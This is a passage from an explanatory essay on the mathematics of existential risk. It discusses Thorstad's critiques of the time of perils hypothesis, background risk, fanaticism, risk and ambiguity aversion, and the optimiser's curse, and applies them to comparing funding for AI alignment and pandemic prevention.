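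The result is very different if the time of perils hypothesis is true. It holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/0.001, or 1,000*v*, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000*v* = 20*v*, 200 times as much as before.

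The next table shows the value of the same cut for different lengths of the dangerous period. Thorstad's figures start at two centuries, and the one-century column comes from the same formula.

| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
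| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 27*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares someone with a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of one weekend to someone with the same chance every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on getting through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

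The model measures time in whole centuries, so it cannot represent work that reduces risk for only a few years. Muñoz Morán rebuilt it in years for Rethink Priorities in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*. In one of his examples, the risk is about 0.22 percent a year for a century and 0.01 percent a year after that, and the universe lasts 10,000 years. A policy that halves the risk for five years is then worth about 29 years of life at today's level, by his formula. If the risk stayed at 0.22 percent after the first century, the same policy would be worth 2.5 years. A brief reduction in risk can therefore be very valuable if the period of high risk is temporary.

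### Why the hypothesis supports more than alignment

People who expect the existential danger to pass often expect aligned AI to end it. If they are right, anything that helps humanity reach aligned AI is more valuable, including protection against a pandemic that would come before it.

Suppose superintelligence arrives in year 10 and has a 10 percent chance of being fatally misaligned. Before then, there is a 1 percent chance of a pandemic that kills everyone. Counting only what happens after the AI arrives, the gains are as follows.

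| Work | If risk stays at 20% a century | If aligned AI cuts it to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the 1% pandemic risk | 0.045*v* | 9*v* |
| Cutting misalignment from 10% to 9% | 0.05*v* | 9.9*v* |

The end of the perils makes alignment work and early pandemic work each 200 times as valuable, so it does not favour one over the other. For the same reason, it does not change most of the earlier rankings. It adds almost nothing to the value of work that would only prevent pandemics after year 10, because the AI would prevent those anyway.

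One earlier ranking does change. In the exposure model, a funder who thought superintelligence might never arrive had to put its chance of arrival above 68 percent before halving misalignment came first. That calculation gave the same value to surviving the century with or without the AI. If only aligned AI can end the perils, survival is worth about 1,000*v* in the futures where it arrives and about 5.5*v* in the others, where a risk of 18 percent a century continues. The two options are then equally good when

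4.0 × 1,000 × *π* = 8.6 × 5.5 × (1 − *π*), so *π* ≈ 1.2 percent

A funder who accepts these values would put misalignment first even if superintelligence had only a 2 percent chance of arriving. Pandemic work would keep its value as a way to help humanity survive until superintelligence arrives, but it would lose nearly all of its relative value as insurance in case superintelligence never does. That is a very large change in priorities to base on one hypothesis about the far future.

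### Doubts that the danger will pass

People who think existential risk is high today usually blame new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain how people will learn to control what they invent.

One explanation for the fall in risk, which Ord takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds that this lacks detail. For example, if countries became more united, each would care about everyone's survival instead of only its own citizens'. A country with 5 percent of the world's people would then have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk, which seems too small an increase to produce the 200-fold fall in risk that the model requires, let alone a larger one.

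Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model of economic growth offers a more developed explanation. As people become richer, buying more things adds less to their lives and staying alive becomes more important, so they move workers and research into safety. Risk rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis but has several doubts. In the model, danger comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists worry about technologies such as AI and synthetic biology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that pushes asteroids away from Earth could push them towards it. Finally, the predicted fall in risk assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, although every country would prefer the others to pay.

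A third explanation is that people will settle other planets. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad replies that this would help little against bioterrorism or misaligned AI.

These doubts leave out the explanation that matters most for interacting risks, which is that AI will end the perils. Thorstad sets it aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. *Time of perils*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Carl Shulman's reasons for thinking that extinction risk could become very low. They include aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI and AI police that enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Whether AI could do this depends on its abilities and on the authority people give it.

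*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, objects to the basic model's constant risk. Superintelligence is a transition risk, so humanity does not face it again every century. If superintelligence is impossible, the risk does not exist. The post puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent, which its author calls a subjective judgement.

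The post also argues that uncertainty about the rate of extinction makes a long future more likely. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, used a rate of 0.1 percent a year, which leaves less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this rate was at least ten times too high. If 0.1 and 0.01 percent are equally likely, the chance of survival is about 18 percent, nearly all of it from the lower rate. Averaging the two rates first would give only 0.4 percent.

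### Cumulative risk and background risk

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticizes the calculations that people use to show that reducing existential risk is cheap. One mistake he finds is confusing risk over the whole future with risk in one century.

Bostrom calculated in 2013 that Earth could support 10¹⁶ lives over another billion years, so reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad answers that this holds only if the reduction raises humanity's chance of surviving the entire billion years by the same amount. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the risk per century would have to be below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than the pessimists' estimate for this century. Achieving Bostrom's reduction may therefore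 require lowering the risk enormously, mostly in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

Another mistake is to ignore background risk. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved by spending $250 billion on biosecurity. They assumed that the money would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1 percent, and that humanity would otherwise last a million years with ten billion people. Thorstad added the chance that something else would end humanity first. The table shows the results for one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three estimates of biological risk.

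| Assumption | Cost per year of life if total risk is 20% a century | If total risk is 1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | $18–50 | $18–50 |
| With background risk | $7,100–20,000 | $18–50 |
| With background risk, and with the money reducing risk only this century | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life, so the corrections can move biosecurity from clearly better than those charities to much worse. The time of perils would reverse most of that change. If total risk were 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent afterwards, the cost in the bottom row would be about $180 to $500.

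The corrections hardly affect the choice between biosecurity and alignment, because they make the future that either would save smaller by about the same proportion. The same applies to correcting the third mistake on Thorstad's list, which is assuming that future populations will be huge even though birth rates fall as countries become richer.

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog accepts that such corrections matter but thinks they are far too small. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a nearly risk-free state is possible and, if it is, a 10 percent chance that humanity would reach it after avoiding one catastrophe. Reducing risk is then a hundredth as valuable as it would be if safety were guaranteed. But some estimates of the future population are as high as 10⁵², and dividing that by a hundred makes little difference.

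A commenter on the post pointed out that this defence changes the argument. The original case was that dangerous technology threatens a large future. The new case also requires a technology that removes nearly all other danger, so it will not persuade people who do not expect superintelligence. This is a drawback for a funder of pandemic work, because the claim that such work is astronomically valuable now depends on AI or some other lasting source of safety.

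Other defenders use examples that don't involve AI. In the comments on *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers 2025), one commenter argued that asteroid monitoring is a well-understood way to help the distant future and does more good than the best global health charity. Another replied that even this case looks weaker if AI is close. A survey might run for three decades, find nothing, and then become irrelevant because an AI could do the job better. Estimates that credit the survey with protecting a vast future leave out this interaction.

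### Whether a small chance of safety is enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks Thorstad draws the wrong conclusion from his doubts about the time of perils hypothesis. In *Rule high stakes in, not out* (2025), Chappell argues that someone who gives the hypothesis only a 1 percent chance should still expect the stakes to be very high, so showing that it is probably false is not enough to rule out high stakes.

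The logic is correct, but the size of the effect depends on how safe the later period would be. The next table again shows the effect of cutting this century's 20 percent risk by a tenth. If the hypothesis is false, the risk stays at 20 percent in the later period.

| Chance that the perils end after this century | Gain if later risk is 0.1% a century | Gain if later risk is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
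| 0% | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1% | 0.3*v* | 200*v* |
| 10% | 2.1*v* | 2,000*v* |
| 100% | 20*v* | 20,000*v* |

A 1 percent chance of the milder version only triples the value of the work. The value becomes astronomical only if the later world is extremely safe for an extremely long time, and that more extreme claim should have a lower probability.

In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, from December 2025, Thorstad calls it a gambit to give a bold claim a modest probability without offering new evidence. Anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes, such as a future in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone for a very long time. Most of these scenarios must have tiny probabilities because they contradict each other. Repeating the gambit also shrinks the expected value. Suppose a funder gives a 1 percent chance each to the current period of high risk ending, to the future population being vast,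 and to the moral theory the argument needs being right. Together, these divide the value by a million.

Chappell replied in the comments that he was explaining how expected value works, not trying to prove that 1 percent was right, and that the Carol scenario is far less credible than the time of perils. Thorstad's original paper needed to show that the time of perils hypothesis is extremely unlikely, but it showed only that several arguments for it are weak. Chappell's 1 percent also needs support. It seems reasonable as the probability of a large fall in risk after aligned AI, since people can describe how that might happen, but much less reasonable as the probability of a billion years with hardly any risk.

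In another exchange, below Chappell's essay, a commenter objected that expecting a vast future requires absurd confidence that the chance of extinction will be low in each distant century. He then withdrew the objection, because the risk in the *N*th century has to fall only as fast as 1/*N*, and assuming this does not seem overconfident.

He may have conceded too much. If the risk is 1 in 5 this century, 1 in 6 in the next, then 1 in 7 and so on, humanity can expect to survive only about 58 of the next ten million centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.5*v*, far below the 20*v* in the earlier example. The expected number of centuries grows extremely slowly as the period considered gets longer, and it is infinite only if the future is infinite. A gradual decline in risk produces astronomical stakes only if later centuries are also much more valuable than this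 one.

### Whether to multiply the premises

Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, took up the AI version of the hypothesis for Rethink Priorities. He wrote down what would have to be true for it to make work on existential risk overwhelmingly valuable, and found 18 premises under four broad claims:

| Broad claim | Examples of the premises |
|---|---|
| Existential risk is high now | Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI; some misaligned AI will seek power |
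| Aligned AI will make the risk very low | It can solve the other risks, stop misaligned AI and stay aligned; no bad actor ever controls it; no unknown danger remains |
| The future will be long and good | Human lives will be good, and the lives of animals and digital minds will not be too bad |
| The future matters morally | More good lives make the world better; future lives count nearly as much as present ones |

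If the premises were independent and each had a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true would be 0.00038 percent. At 75 percent each, it would be 0.56 percent. Bernard thinks a low probability is reasonable, and warns that anyone relying only on this argument may have to base decisions on chances below 1 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities of all 18 premises is unfair, as Bernard partly acknowledges. He gives the numbers only as an illustration and says that some premises may be unnecessary. One commenter noted that the argument would work even if AI were the only existential risk, and Bernard agreed. There may also be ways to end the perils without AI. People who break a claim into many steps also tend to underestimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones are true.

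The premises are also linked. An AI that could eliminate the danger from pandemics could probably stop misaligned AI too. If the five premises in the second row of the table are independent and each has a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 3 percent. But they could depend on a common cause, such as whether one trustworthy system becomes dominant. If that is as likely as not, and each premise has a 90 percent chance when it happens and a 10 percent chance when it doesn't, each premise still has a 50 percent chance overall. The chance that all five are true, however, rises to about 30 percent.

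When risks interact, multiplying the premises' probabilities creates a further problem, because a false premise can make some work more valuable. If alignment turns out to be easy, the first row of the table is partly false and alignment research matters less. But aligned AI is then more likely to end the perils, so it matters more to survive any pandemic that comes first. A low probability for the whole list therefore weakens the argument without weakening the case for every kind of work it supports.

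Bernard told a commenter that he was least sure about the second claim, especially whether AI could drastically reduce the other risks and stay aligned almost indefinitely. He thought the least plausible premise was that there are no unknown dangers. Better evidence on these few points would be more useful than a probability for each of the 18 premises.

### Small probabilities of vast value

Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh a near-certain smaller one. Even someone who accepts all the numbers may refuse to do this. One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad lists several proposed thresholds: about 1 in 100,000 for Condorcet, 1 in a million for Borel, and 5 in 10 quadrillion for Bradley Monton.

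Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reply that the case for work on existential risk does not depend on such tiny probabilities. They suggest that spending a billion dollars well has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. People wear helmets to guard against much smaller risks, such as the 1 in a million chance of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride. Thorstad answers that the best outcomes also depend on uncertain claims about the time of perils and about ethics, which lower the probability further.

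A threshold is not a reason to spread money over several risks. If a billion dollars has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, a million-dollar share has a chance of roughly 1 in 100 million. Borel's threshold would then exclude every share, even though the programme as a whole passes. Dividing the money among more risks would make each programme smaller and more likely to fall below the threshold. It seems better to judge everyone's work together, but the threshold is then little help in deciding where the next dollar should go.

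Limiting how much future value counts gives a funder a reason to protect people in futures without superintelligence, and so to spread effort. Suppose the funder counts no more than 100 centuries of future value, however long humanity lasts. In the earlier comparison, the probability of superintelligence needed for misalignment to take priority then rises from about 1 percent to 11 percent. If the funder cares only about surviving this century, the required probability returns to 68 percent. But any particular limit is arbitrary, and the funder has to accept that adding good centuries beyond it makes the world no better.

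### Aversion to risk and ambiguity

Expected value treats a certain gain of one point of survival as equal to a 10 percent chance of gaining ten points, but many people would prefer the certain gain. Thorstad mentions aversion to risk and to ambiguity as possible objections to gambling on preventing existential catastrophe, citing Richard Pettigrew on risk and Lara Buchak on ambiguity.

Risk aversion has less effect on the ranking than it seems to. If humanity either survives or does not, and survival is always equally good, even a very cautious person should choose whatever makes survival most likely. That person should be indifferent between the certain gain of one point and the gamble on ten, because both give humanity the same overall chance of survival.

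Donors may instead be cautious about whether their own money achieves anything. Suppose each of two projects has an independent 10 percent chance of working. Putting all the money into one gives a 10 percent chance of reducing existential risk by two points. Splitting it gives a 19 percent chance of reducing the risk by at least one point. The average reduction is 0.2 points either way, so splitting makes the donor less likely to have wasted all the money but doesn't help humanity any more on average. Wanting to avoid that waste is a weak reason to split the money, and it doesn't justify accepting a lower average reduction.

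Caution matters more if some futures are worse than extinction. Suppose survival has a 90 percent chance of leading to a good future and a 10 percent chance of leading to an equally bad one. If extinction counts as zero, someone who gives bad outcomes ten times the weight of good ones would score survival at 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1. They should favour work that makes the future better, such as preventing a permanent dictatorship, over refuges that only keep people alive. Their caution changes which work ranks first, but it doesn't support splitting resources more evenly.

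Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. Suppose a funder has no idea how likely superintelligence is to arrive this century, and a budget would reduce existential risk by these amounts:

| Use of the budget | If superintelligence arrives | If it never arrives |
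|---|---|---|
| All on alignment | 0.40 points | 0 points |
| All on pandemics | 0.10 points | 0.40 points |
| 43% on alignment, 57% on pandemics | 0.23 points | 0.23 points |

A funder who wants the best guaranteed result should split effort between the two kinds of work, because each succeeds where the other does worst. Unlike risk aversion, ambiguity aversion can therefore favour spreading effort.

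The reply is that people usually know something about the probabilities, and ignoring that knowledge makes their spending less effective on average. If superintelligence had a 50 percent chance of arriving, the split would achieve about 8 percent less on average than spending everything on pandemics. At a 90 percent chance, it would achieve 36 percent less than spending everything on alignment. The split is a sensible precaution when estimates range widely on both sides of the break-even point, but it gives up a lot of expected benefit when nearly all of them are on the same side.

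### Choosing the winner among noisy estimates

A funder who compares many uncertain estimates and picks the highest will usually be disappointed. Suppose ten projects all have a true value of 1, and each estimate has a typical error of 0.5. The highest estimate will be about 1.8 on average, and the project with that estimate ranks first by luck, even though nobody was biased. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

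The remedy is to move each estimate towards what similar projects usually achieve, moving the less reliable estimates further. Suppose projects have an average value of 1 and typically differ from it by 1. An alignment project has an estimate of 5 with a typical error of 2, and a pandemic project has an estimate of 3 with a typical error of 0.5. If the values and errors follow bell curves, the alignment estimate should keep one-fifth of its distance from the average and the pandemic estimate four-fifths. The corrected values are 1.8 and 2.6, so the pandemic project now ranks higher.

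Noise reduces confidence in every ranking, but correcting for it can change the order only when some estimates are noisier than others. If both estimates were equally unreliable, the correction would just bring them closer together. Estimates for alignment are probably noisier, since researchers cannot test their methods on a superintelligence. The correction is itself a rough estimate, because nobody knows the right average or the size of the errors.

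Errors in expected value estimates can also tend in the same direction. Mathers notes Thorstad's argument that finding several mistakes that inflate the value of the future is a reason to expect more of them, but adds that Thorstad has probably not looked as hard for mistakes that understate it. Errors about the value of the future affect the estimates for both alignment and early pandemic work, so errors in tractability matter more for choosing between the two.

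Noise in the estimates does not alone justify splitting the budget, because if every extra dollar achieved the same amount, the funder should still give everything to the project with the highest corrected value. When returns diminish, the corrected values should also guide how much each project gets. With logarithmic returns and the example's values as weights, the correction cuts alignment's share of the budget from 63 percent to 41 percent. Uncertainty is also a reason to pay for some work on each risk, but mainly when the results will show which estimate was wrong before the money runs out.
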